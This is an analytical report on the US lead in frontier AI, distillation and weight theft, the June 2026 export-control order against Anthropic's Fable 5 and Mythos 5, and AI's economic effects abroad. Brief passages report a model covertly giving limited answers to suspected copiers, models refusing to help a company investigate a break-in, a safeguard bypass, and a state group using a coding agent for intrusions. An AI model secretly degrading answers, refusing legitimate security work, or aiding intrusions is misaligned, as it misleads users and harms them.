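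Lifland and colleagues tried several methods, and most of the resulting dates fall between February 2027 and mid-2028. Several of the methods rely on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own figures and staff surveys, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The group's record is also mixed. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, predicted faster progress than occurred on most quantitative measures. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace, an estimate they later revised to about 75%. However, they now think AI's contribution to research is five months ahead of the scenario.

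The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel has also moved his forecast earlier. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months (Patel, 2026, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*).

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects slower change. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), he debates Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. They mainly disagree about how likely a "software-only singularity" is, in which AI keeps making AI research more efficient although the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. This requires each improvement to make the next one easier to find, and efficiency to multiply many times before the process runs out. Erdil thinks the evidence supports only a 10–20% chance of this in the next three years, while Kokotajlo puts the chance at over 50%.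 Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040.

If progress depends on more chips, as Erdil's view implies, the American lead will follow countries' shares of compute, which change slowly. If Kokotajlo is right, a leader could pull away within months without adding any chips, and export controls would have much less time to work.

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, a paper on how states would act without an international agreement, concludes that the leader's advantage can only grow if AI automates most of AI research and the best AI also produces the fastest improvements. A follower would then never catch up through its own research. Arithmetic gives this some support, because a follower that repeats the same accelerating path six months later has a smaller and smaller fraction of what the leader has. But the conclusion is too strong, because improvements could become harder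 to find, and once growth slowed, the ratio between them would shrink again. A follower could also steal the leader's work. In either case, what the leader did with its advantage in the meantime would matter more than whether the advantage was permanent.

### Secrecy, copying and theft

Followers have saved time by learning what works from the leader. One method is distillation, in which a developer sends many prompts to a stronger model and trains its own model on the answers. DeepSeek showed how well this can work when it released its R1 model in January 2025. It trained much smaller models on about 800,000 examples, mostly written by R1, and they became far better at mathematics and programming.

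American companies try to stop competitors from training on their models' outputs. They ban it in their terms of service, close suspicious accounts and usually show only a summary of a model's reasoning, since the full reasoning would be better training material. The practice is still hard to stop completely. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation, and the number of exchanges does not measure how much the Chinese models improved as a result.

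Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, expects the lag of open models to grow from about four months, because distillation requires access to the model being copied. He thinks American companies will keep more of their best models private, or restrict who can use them, just as those models start to speed up research. Followers would then have less to copy when they most need it.

Companies also guard their methods. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and said it aimed to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

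Training methods are harder to keep secret than model weights. A large model's weights take up terabytes, and a company can watch for transfers of that size. A training recipe (the mix of data, the order of the training stages, the settings that failed) can fit in a document, or an employee who changes jobs can remember it. Lifland and colleagues think that if an American company trained a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe and perhaps the weights. The recipe would be less useful to a country with few chips, because it would still have to train the model. Stolen weights would give it the finished model at once, though it would still need chips to run many copies.

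American companies can also use Chinese advances, because Chinese developers publish model weights and detailed technical papers. A published advance may therefore help China's reputation without shortening its lag.

### Why old capabilities get cheap

Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, a capability costs less than a quarter as much after seven months. A dependent state willing to use last year's AI can get it for a small fraction of last year's price.

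Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, scores 148.2 on Epoch AI's index, close to the 150.0 of OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot used 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train its model, about an eleventh of the 6.6 × 10^25 it estimates for GPT-5, though the GPT-5 figure is speculative. Better algorithms probably explain some of the difference, and distillation may too.

Falling compute requirements help followers much less in reaching the current frontier than in reaching a fixed level of performance, because the leader benefits from them too and also buys more chips. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year, while developers increase the raw computing in the largest training runs about 4.5-fold. At those rates, a country with a fixed number of chips could do three times as much with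 them each year and would eventually pass any given level. But the leader would gain the same factor of three and another 4.5 from extra hardware, so the ratio of its effective compute to the country's would grow about 4.5-fold a year, even as the country's best model improved.

Whether trailing the United States is a problem for a country depends on what it wants to do with AI. A hospital that needs accurate summaries of medical notes may be satisfied once a model is good enough, and after that care only about price. But in hacking or commercial research, people compete against users of the best model, so what counts as good enough keeps rising.

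### Whether open weights will continue

Most countries benefit from falling costs through open-weight models, the best of which are Chinese. Chinese developers have reasons to keep releasing them. Free weights attract users abroad who would hesitate to send their data to China, and a company short of chips can let users run its models on their own. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) describes cheap, "good enough" open models as part of a wider Chinese bet on broad adoption, exports and becoming the supplier that much of the developing world relies on, whereas the United States is betting on having the most capable models. If this is right, Beijing would give up influence by stopping the releases.

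But publishing model weights costs developers revenue, since anyone with enough chips can offer the model without paying them, unless the licence requires it. Chinese AI firms already earn little compared with American ones. Alibaba has begun to hold back some of its strongest models. Epoch AI lists Qwen3-Max, from September 2025, and Qwen 3.6 Plus, from spring 2026, as available only through Alibaba's API, although Alibaba published the weights of a large Qwen3 model in July 2025. Moonshot attached restrictions to Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025 but released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6 without any. The companies follow different policies, and one company's decision to stop publishing weights would not end the supply of published models.

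Safety concerns could also change the policy of publishing models openly. Once an open model can find serious flaws in software, foreign criminals can use it against Chinese banks as easily as against American ones. Chinese developers will also have less reason to publish their best work as they become more successful, because a developer with the world's best model would give away its lead by publishing it.

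If Chinese companies stopped releasing model weights, other countries could keep using the last ones released or turn to American ones. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scores 140.8 on Epoch AI's index, compared with 151.6 for the Chinese model Kimi K2.6. American companies could release the weights of better models, but they currently have less reason to because they can sell access instead.

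### What forecasters expect, and how to test it

Leicht expects the lead to grow, mainly because American companies can use their best models for research, reinvest their larger revenues in chips and restrict what competitors see. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* reaches the same conclusion if AI automates its own research, but its forecast is much less definite if progress levels off before then. Segal thinks middle powers will never catch up if frontier models keep requiring huge amounts of energy, compute and capital and if AI can rapidly improve itself. CFR expects China's chip shortage to get worse because its demand is growing faster than its production.

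Those who expect the lead to shrink point to what Chinese developers have already done with few chips. Liao expects better systems to make up for weaker chips, and Hugging Face raises the possibility of a global AI industry centred on China. JPMorganChase assumes that China will develop models comparable to Anthropic's Mythos. That would close today's gap, but American developers will have improved their own models by then, so a gap may remain.

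China could also take the lead. It has the electricity and the engineers, but it lacks advanced chips. Epoch AI does not expect China to produce its own advanced lithography machines until after 2030. Huawei plans to stack layers of circuits in its AI chips, but not until 2030, two years after Nvidia expects to ship something similar. If Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation is about right, China has a decade after 2030 in which to overtake, but if AI automates research in 2027, China's chip industry will mature too late to affect the outcome.

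The lead could end sooner if American companies paused. Lifland and colleagues want the industry to pause or slow down before it trains a superhuman AI researcher, and they want an international agreement to follow. If only American companies stopped and Chinese developers continued at their present pace, a seven-month lead would disappear in about seven months. Theft could shorten that, and so could a new training method that needs far fewer chips, if a Chinese developer found it first and kept it secret.

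A constant lag in months fits both camps' views, so a better test is whether the lag grows as American research speeds up. If Chinese developers still reach each level about seven months after the Americans, they are speeding up too, and the leader's methods or models must be spreading. If the lag rises to ten months and then to 15, the advantage is staying with the leader. The comparison should include unreleased models, which outsiders can measure only if companies give evaluators such as METR access.

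Anthropic offered Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, so competitors had little chance to distil it. If Chinese models still reach its general level around March 2027, as scaling01's trend predicts, restricting access will have done little to slow them. This test is imperfect because OpenAI began selling GPT-5.5, which has similar hacking ability, to the public in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

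## How a government cuts foreigners off from a model

Anthropic itself chose which organisations could use Mythos Preview. Since June 2026 the American government has also influenced who gets the best models, and it has shown that it can cut foreigners off completely. Its main tool is export control, which the United States designed for machines, materials and technical documents that people send abroad. These controls are poorly suited to hosted models, because foreigners can use a model while it stays on an American server. The government has tried to control both the weights, which a company can copy to another country, and the use of the model.

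### The AI Diffusion Framework

On January 13, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Earlier controls had covered chips and chipmaking equipment, and the Framework extended them to the weights of closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations. Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) explains that the Framework exempted models whose developers had published the weights. The Framework also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, presumably because foreigners who were denied the closed model could download the open one.

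The Framework sorted the world into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Advanced chips | Weights of covered models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 allies | Almost no limits | Almost no limits |
| 2 | Most other countries | Limited quantities | Only from American or allied companies, and only into secure storage |
| 3 | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others | Presumption of refusal | Presumption of refusal |

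The 18 allies were Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and 11 other European countries, including France, Germany and the Netherlands. Israel, Singapore and Poland were in the second tier. A company's tier also depended on where its ultimate parent was headquartered, so a Chinese firm could not get better treatment by opening a subsidiary in Germany.

BIS designed some of the chip limits to preserve a lag. A data centre company from a second-tier country could apply for a larger allowance, but BIS set the cap on that allowance about 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster it thought the most advanced models would need. American and allied cloud companies with a general authorisation could put no more than 7% of their AI compute in any one second-tier country.

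The Framework also applied to closed models that foreign companies trained abroad on chips covered by American rules, which meant nearly all advanced chips. A French developer that crossed the threshold would have had to follow American rules to send its own model's weights to Brazil. Gibson Dunn doubted that BIS could enforce this.

The Framework would have had little effect on customers who used a model over the internet. It covered weights and not the models themselves, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). A bank in Warsaw could have kept using ChatGPT, but OpenAI could not have stored covered weights in a Polish data centre without the required security.

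Companies had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The deadline was May 15, 2025. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule and told officials not to enforce it. The bureau's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) attributes the decision to the burden on companies and the damage to relations with dozens of countries from "downgrading them to second-tier status". The bureau promised a replacement. A year later, when the government wanted to restrict a model, it relied on older, more general powers.

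### How a letter can restrict a model

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require licences for exports that affect national security. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. The act also allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.

A new regulation usually takes months, because the government publishes a draft and invites comments. BIS can avoid the delay by sending a company an "is informed" letter, which tells that company alone that it needs a licence for a particular export. The duty begins as soon as the company gets the letter. Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that BIS had already used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

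The restriction also applies inside the United States. Releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person there is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. American citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons, but a Canadian engineer on a work visa in San Francisco does, so showing her a controlled design would count as exporting it to Canada.

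### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Allies were asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos models well before the order. Anthropic had limited the models to partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* that at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate the models, and that EU institutions openly demanded access. Stanciuc describes the US government as going back and forth between export controls and wider allied access through Glasswing.

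On June 2, 2026, President Trump issued an executive order that set up voluntary government testing of advanced models before release. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, got the testing period cut to 30 days while others pushed to make testing mandatory, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026). One clause specifies that nothing in the section of the order containing it authorises mandatory licensing of new models.

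A week later, on June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which use the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards and gave a small number of Glasswing partners Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards. A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had helped test Fable 5 and approved its release, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

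Researchers at Amazon, an investor in Anthropic, then reportedly found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about it. According to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026), about 24 hours of hurried talks followed. At 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

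Lutnick's letter required Anthropic to get a licence before providing either model to any foreign person anywhere, including its own foreign employees in the United States. He cited the risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models, and he threatened criminal and civil penalties. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, since an internet address may show where a user is but not whether she is a citizen. Within hours the company switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, but kept its older models available.

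Many customers reached the models through other software, such as a sales tool or an automated agent, which may send requests on behalf of staff in several countries. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to trace all such connections. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. In this respect the order was harsher on allies than the Diffusion Framework, since it treated users in Canada the same as users in Russia.

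The two sides disagreed about how serious the finding was. Sacks said it allowed the "operability of a cyber weapon", and that Anthropic had refused a request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official said the company's conduct had brought on the controls (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*). Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had seen only a narrow bypass, which exposed a few minor, already known vulnerabilities. It argued that applying the same standard to every developer would stop nearly all new releases. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company.

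In tests that Anthropic later published in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several less capable models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities. In one case Fable 5 had also written code to demonstrate an attack, and every model Anthropic tried could do this too, even its small Haiku 4.5. If the tests are right, the finding gave foreign attackers nothing they could not get elsewhere. The government may have feared that the same bypass, or a better one, would unlock the abilities that Fable 5 shares with Mythos 5, and these tests cannot rule that out. Anthropic also had an obvious interest in the result. Rasser notes that in late July it was still unclear whether any third party had checked Amazon's claims.

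### How the order ended

On June 26 Lutnick exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption covered Anthropic's foreign employees and those of the partners, which were American organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. A foreign engineer at an approved American company could therefore use Mythos 5, but an allied government could not. Fable 5 remained under the order, so for four days the government allowed limited use of Mythos 5 but not of Fable 5, which had more safeguards.

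The government lifted the remaining controls on June 30. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. Customers got Fable 5 back on July 1, according to both Anthropic and Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026), though some accounts give June 30, the day the controls ended.

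OpenAI faced a milder restriction. It showed the government what its new model, GPT-5.6, could do. On June 26, at the government's request, it limited access to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. OpenAI called this a short-term step and expected to widen access within weeks.

The June order raised the suspicion that the government was punishing Anthropic. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon had labelled it a supply chain risk. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order. The limits on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 suggest that officials were also worried about hacking abilities in general, but OpenAI received a request, while Anthropic received a letter that threatened prosecution. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that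 other agencies had not formally reviewed the order and that the law did not require them to, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Whether using a model is an export

Most lawyers who have written about the order agree that model weights can be controlled technology, because a developer that gives a foreigner the weights has handed over the technology itself. The dispute is about ordinary users, who never see the weights.

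BIS's past statements support the critics. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Companies have relied on these opinions for years, and BIS still had them on its website in June 2026. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that, in a 2016 rule, BIS said potential access to a technology was not a "release" of it. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that BIS lacks this authority now. The bill is weaker evidence than the opinions, since legislators sometimes pass a law just to remove doubt.

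The government could argue that using a model amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. Harvard Law Review compares this with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, but BIS's rules still don't treat giving object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export. The comparison is imperfect because distillation can work very well. But the copier still gets a new model that imitates the original, and doesn't see the original's weights or design.

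Rozenshtein suggests a better argument for the government. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which include some equipment and software for cyberattacks. An answer that explained how to build such software could therefore be an export, even if access to the model was not. This argument would cover dangerous answers but not translations or recipes. To justify a complete ban on foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not block the dangerous answers, and the two sides disagreed about whether they could. Lutnick did not make this argument in his letter, which named the two models but did not identify any controlled items they would help to produce.

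The letter also relied on a rule about military intelligence services in particular countries, such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners from every country. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials grounds to worry about those services, but it finds no precedent for restricting every foreign person on that basis.

BIS could also publish a temporary control with technical thresholds that applied to every developer, as Mayer Brown suggests. The Treasury could use sanctions law, as it already does to stop companies providing some cloud services to Russia. But that law exempts "informational materials", which might include a model's answers.

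No court has ruled on any of this. Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and has employees in Canada, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on June 23. It claimed "immediate, irreparable, and existential" harm, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). The government lifted the controls a week later and Legion dropped the case, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

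The lack of a ruling helps the government because a short order can achieve its purpose before a judge decides whether it is legal, and a company that ignores it risks prosecution in the meantime. It is also unclear who would be responsible under a future order. Many developers argue that users should bear most of the duties, since the technology stays in the United States, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*.

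### Who chooses the users now

Anthropic had voluntarily let the government test the model early and worked with it to reduce the risks, but the government still restricted the model in its June order. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) therefore questions how voluntary the review process is. A developer that declines a request now knows that the government may respond with a letter.

In mid-July, CNBC reported, citing two people familiar with the matter, that the administration was deciding which companies and organisations could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Until then, Anthropic had chosen the partners in its Glasswing programme, and OpenAI had chosen the partners in a similar programme called Daybreak. Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, writes that both companies' partner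 lists now need government approval under a programme called Gold Eagle.

The White House called participation voluntary and denied that it approves releases by private companies. But when Lutnick lifted the controls in the June case, he had said his department worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

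Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly warned other G7 leaders in June that the ban showed the danger of relying on American models. On June 30 Anthropic said it was still working with the US government to extend Mythos 5 to more Glasswing partners, including foreign ones. When NATO met in Ankara on July 7 and 8, Fable 5 was back on sale around the world, but allies still needed Washington's agreement to use Mythos 5. Stanciuc expected the summit's official programme to barely mention the subject and the arguments to take place outside the formal sessions.

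Members of Congress objected mainly to the lack of rules. A June 18 letter published by Representative Liccardo's office (2026) questioned the new use of the 2018 act. On August 3 five senators asked the administration to explain its standards, its legal authority and how a company could appeal. In the same letter, published by Senator Gillibrand's office (2026), they asked how officials would avoid cutting off allied users. The senators want Congress to put the process into law, but it had not done so by early December.

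The administration wrote a framework but had not published it by October 13. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system and lists among the unknowns which models it covers and whether it prevents companies from sharing them with foreign governments. An ally that wants a new model in late 2026 has no published rule to consult, whereas under the Diffusion Framework Poland could read which tier it was in and what it would have to do to get more chips.

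Companies also restrict access for their own reasons. On June 11, the day before the order, Anthropic apologised because Fable 5 had been giving limited answers to users suspected of trying to copy it, without telling them. On November 30 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The pause does not single out foreigners, but if Anthropic still gives new models to selected partners, it will matter more who chooses those partners and whether any are foreign.

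### The case for and against withholding

Foreign states have already misused hosted models. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 organisations, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. The AI did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, and a few of the intrusions succeeded. Newer models are far more capable. One of them, Mythos, found vulnerabilities in classified American systems within hours in a government test, according to Stanciuc.

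If defenders get such a model months before attackers do, they can repair their software first. Matthew Ferren, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War*, writes that this was the White House's plan. Officials reportedly turned to restrictions after learning that unauthorised people had gained access to restricted models and that users could sometimes bypass the safeguards on public ones.

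Ferren thinks restrictions waste the time the American lead provides. He wants as many defenders as possible to use the tools before China catches up, even if some attackers get them too. His argument is strong for established uses, such as finding faults in a company's own software. It is weaker for a model that can plan and carry out a whole attack, because an attacker needs only one victim that has not yet fixed its software. A restriction on Mythos 5 is therefore easier to justify than one on Fable 5.

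Preventing the theft of a model's weights is a poor reason to cut off users by nationality. A thief would take the weights from the developer's computers, and cutting off customers doesn't make those computers safer. The Diffusion Framework dealt with theft more directly by requiring secure storage of the weights.

A nationality rule may not stop copying, even though copying requires access. Anthropic said that the Chinese developers it accused of copying Claude had used fraudulent accounts, and people who open such accounts would presumably lie about their citizenship too. Switching the model off for everyone stops them but also cuts off every honest user. Limiting each customer's usage and watching for suspicious patterns would do less harm, although a copier can spread its requests over many accounts.

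The five senators argue that unpredictable restrictions push customers towards Chinese models. They point out that the share price of one Chinese developer, which is on an American trade blacklist, roughly doubled after the June order. The rise reflects what investors expected and doesn't measure how many customers switched, and other news may have contributed to it. The senators also mention that a company OpenAI's models broke into during a test in July had to investigate the break-in with a Chinese model because the American ones refused to help. Those refusals came from the developers' own safeguards, so clearer export rules would have prevented them only if companies were being overcautious for fear of the government, as the senators suspect.

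Low prices and open weights were already drawing users to Chinese models before June, so the order's effect is hard to isolate. It probably matters most to customers that a sudden interruption would badly harm, such as banks and hospitals. They can more easily accept a model that is a few months old than one they may lose without warning, and running a Chinese open-weight model on their own machines avoids that risk.

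Better rules could reduce the harm from a shutdown while leaving the government able to act. Anthropic is working with other companies on a common scale for rating ways to bypass a model's safeguards. The scale would cover how much a bypass adds to existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack and how easily others could find it. Anthropic says the June finding would have scored low on at least the first criterion. A government might weigh the criteria differently, but it would have to explain why a finding justified a shutdown. Rasser wants Congress to create a review agency with its own emergency powers, so that officials have milder options than a worldwide licence requirement. He also wants the United States and its allies to work towards recognising one another's reviews. That would give allies some say before a model was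 shut off, which none of them had in June.

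## What the gap does to other countries' economies

Most foreigners can buy the best American models, except during episodes like the June shutdown, so the effect on their economies depends on how much of the benefit they keep after paying. That share depends on how many companies sell good models, who owns the things a model has to work with, and how fast AI makes economies grow. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects a modest boost to growth, which would leave most countries slightly further behind the United States. A few researchers expect growth so fast that one country could end up producing nearly everything.

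### How buyers and sellers divide the gains

To make money from an AI model, a company also needs factories, staff who know the trade, records, suppliers and customers, which economists call complementary inputs. An essay from the research organisation Forethought points out that most of these inputs are outside the United States. The country produces about a quarter of the world's output, so roughly three-quarters of the businesses that AI could improve are elsewhere.

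Suppose an American model saves a German machine maker €10 million a year and costs €1 million to run. If only one company sells such a model, it can charge nearly €10 million and keep almost the whole gain. If several companies sell equally good ones, they will undercut each other until the price is close to €1 million, and the German firm will keep about €9 million. It may have to pass some of that on to its customers if its competitors use AI too.

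Open-weight models also limit what a seller can charge. If a free Chinese model would save the firm €8 million and cost €1 million to run, the firm would gain €7 million by using it. It would therefore pay at most €3 million for an American model worth €10 million to it. Sellers can charge more as their models get further ahead of the free ones.

Optimists expect buyers to keep most of the gain. Forethought notes that producers of general-purpose technologies have often captured only a small part of the value they created. *Global Economic and Financial Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Barhoumi, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2026), an account of an IMF workshop, also reports that the price of using some frontier models has fallen by over 99%.

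Tom Davidson extends this argument to much more powerful AI in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He imagines American AI systems telling German workers how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation, also in Germany. If several American companies competed to provide this help, German firms might get most of the profit.

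Pessimists doubt that the competition will last. Training a frontier model costs so much that few companies can do it, and a government can restrict who buys the result. Participants in the IMF workshop also expected some production to move. Once robots do most of the work, a manufacturer has less reason to stay where wages are low and more reason to go where energy is reliable and AI is easy to get. Davidson suggests that American companies could also gradually buy up factories abroad, so that a factory in Germany, for example, would stay there but its profits would go to American owners.

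Governments could lose tax revenue even if production stays in the country. If a French insurer replaces an employee earning €40,000 with a €5,000 AI subscription, France loses the income tax and social contributions on that salary. It can tax the insurer's extra €35,000 of profit, though at a lower rate. If the AI company can charge €35,000 for the subscription, only €5,000 of extra profit is left in France. Barhoumi and colleagues suggest that governments should rely more on taxing capital and monopoly profits as wages shrink, but this is harder when the capital and monopolies are abroad.

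So far the AI boom has mostly helped the countries that build the models or supply the hardware. The United States and China account for more than three-quarters of net demand for imports of chips and other AI equipment, according to Fortune's *Just 32 countries account for 95% of global economic growth, IMF warns* (2026). The number of countries that make up 95% of the world's growth was 54 in April and is now 32. AI only partly explains the drop, because a war had also raised energy prices and hurt countries that import oil and gas. Countries that supply the hardware are also at risk if the boom ends. South Korea's stock market fell 5.5% on the day the IMF published these figures, as investors across Asia sold AI shares.

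### What the IMF's model predicts

The most detailed international estimate comes from Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Impact of AI*, an IMF working paper. They start with an assumed productivity gain for one benchmark country and adjust it for every other region:

gain = benchmark gain × (exposure × preparedness, relative to the benchmark country) × access

Exposure is the share of workers in jobs that AI could greatly affect. Preparedness is an IMF index of digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. Access is 1 if a region can get all the AI technology it wants, and lower if it can't. The authors put the results into a model of the world economy with trade, investment and interest rates, and calculated how much higher each region's output would be after ten years.

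| Region | Share of world output | Extra output, high case | Extra output, low case |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.1% | 5.4% | 1.8% |
| Other advanced economies | 17.4% | 4.7% | 1.6% |
| EU and Switzerland | 18.2% | 4.4% | 1.5% |
| China | 16.8% | 3.5% | 1.2% |
| Emerging economies in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa | 7.1% | 3.2% | 1.1% |
| Emerging economies in Asia, including Russia | 8.5% | 3.0% | 1.0% |
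| Low-income countries | 1.5% | 2.7% | 0.9% |

The United States gains twice as much as low-income countries in percentage terms, but this widens the gap between them only slightly. Even in the high case, low-income countries' output falls by about 2.5% relative to America's over the decade, and Europe's falls by about 1%.

Cerutti and colleagues also modeled a scenario in which export restrictions halve access for low-income countries and for emerging economies other than China. Those countries' extra output shrinks by about one percentage point, or roughly a third. The scenario leaves Europe, Japan and other advanced economies with full access, so it does not cover a shutdown like the one in June 2026. If Europe also lost a third of its gain, its output would be about 1.5% lower by the end of the decade.

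All these figures depend on the benchmark. The high case assumes that AI raises American productivity by 4.3% over ten years, and the low case assumes 1.5%. Economists using a common framework have produced estimates from 0.7% to 6.8%. None of these figures describes an economy in which AI does most of the work. The paper also measures exposure by people's jobs, so it may underestimate how much AI could improve robots and other machines. This limitation matters most for manufacturing countries such as China.

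The IMF has since become a little more optimistic. In *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong*, IMF head Georgieva (2026) wrote that AI could add about half a percentage point a year to world growth over the next decade. That comes to about 5% in total, compared with nearly 4% in the working paper's high case. She also warned that AI could reduce labour income and erode the tax base.

### Countries that use AI more than Americans do

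A country can use frontier models widely without building them. Stanford HAI ranks the United States only 24th in the share of people who use generative AI, at about 28%. The share is about 61% in Singapore and more than half in the United Arab Emirates. The figures suggest that good internet access, skills and government encouragement matter more for adoption than having the developers in the country.

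High adoption does not guarantee a high economic return. These surveys count someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a month the same as a programmer who runs several AI agents all day. An American company that redesigns its whole business around AI could gain more than a Singaporean one whose staff all use it for emails. But wide use gives a middle power a base of experienced workers, and it weakens the pessimistic view that foreign users are mere bystanders.

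AI use is much lower in poor countries. The United Nations Development Programme's *The Next Great Divergence* reports that AI has 1.2 billion users, nearly 70% of them in developing countries. But those countries have more than four-fifths of the world's people, so their use per person is still below that of rich countries. In some rich economies, two in three people use AI tools, compared with about 5% in many low-income ones.

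### Poorer countries

Most middle powers have the electricity, data centres and trained staff to use AI, so they worry mainly about its price and whether they will be allowed to buy it. Many poorer countries lack these basics. By Georgieva's estimate, low-income countries are only about a third as well equipped with digital infrastructure as rich ones. According to *AI could help developing countries reduce inequality* (Roy, 2026), jobs in rich countries are also more than three times as likely to be exposed to automation by generative AI as jobs in poorer countries. Workers in poorer countries are therefore less likely to lose their jobs to generative AI, but their economies also have less to gain from it.

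Low wages also slow adoption. *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), published by the American philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, gives the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year and replaces one worker. In Seattle, where the worker costs $65,000, the employer saves $15,000. In Lilongwe, the capital of Malawi, the worker costs $2,000, so the employer would lose $48,000 by buying the robot and has to wait until robots become much cheaper.

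If machines are ten times more expensive relative to labour in a poor country than in a rich one, and their cost halves every three years, the poor country should automate about ten years later. Other technologies have had similar delays. Poor countries got the internet about six years after rich ones, but smartphones took about 15 years to reach half the people in sub-Saharan Africa.

Coefficient Giving then assumes that rich economies automate completely over 15 years and end up growing 18% a year. In this scenario, after 25 years, average income in low- and middle-income countries outside China, which have 5.4 billion people, is about a fifth of what it would be if they had adopted AI immediately.

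How much income a country loses by starting late depends mostly on the growth rate. Ten years of growth at 18% multiplies income about fivefold, so a country that starts ten years late would have about a fifth of the income it would otherwise have had. If AI adds only half a point a year, as Georgieva suggests, the same delay would leave income about 5% lower. Coefficient Giving acknowledges that most economists expect AI to raise growth by only tenths of a point. It also concedes that if robots remain bad at physical work, poorer countries could specialise in it, since they have many young people.

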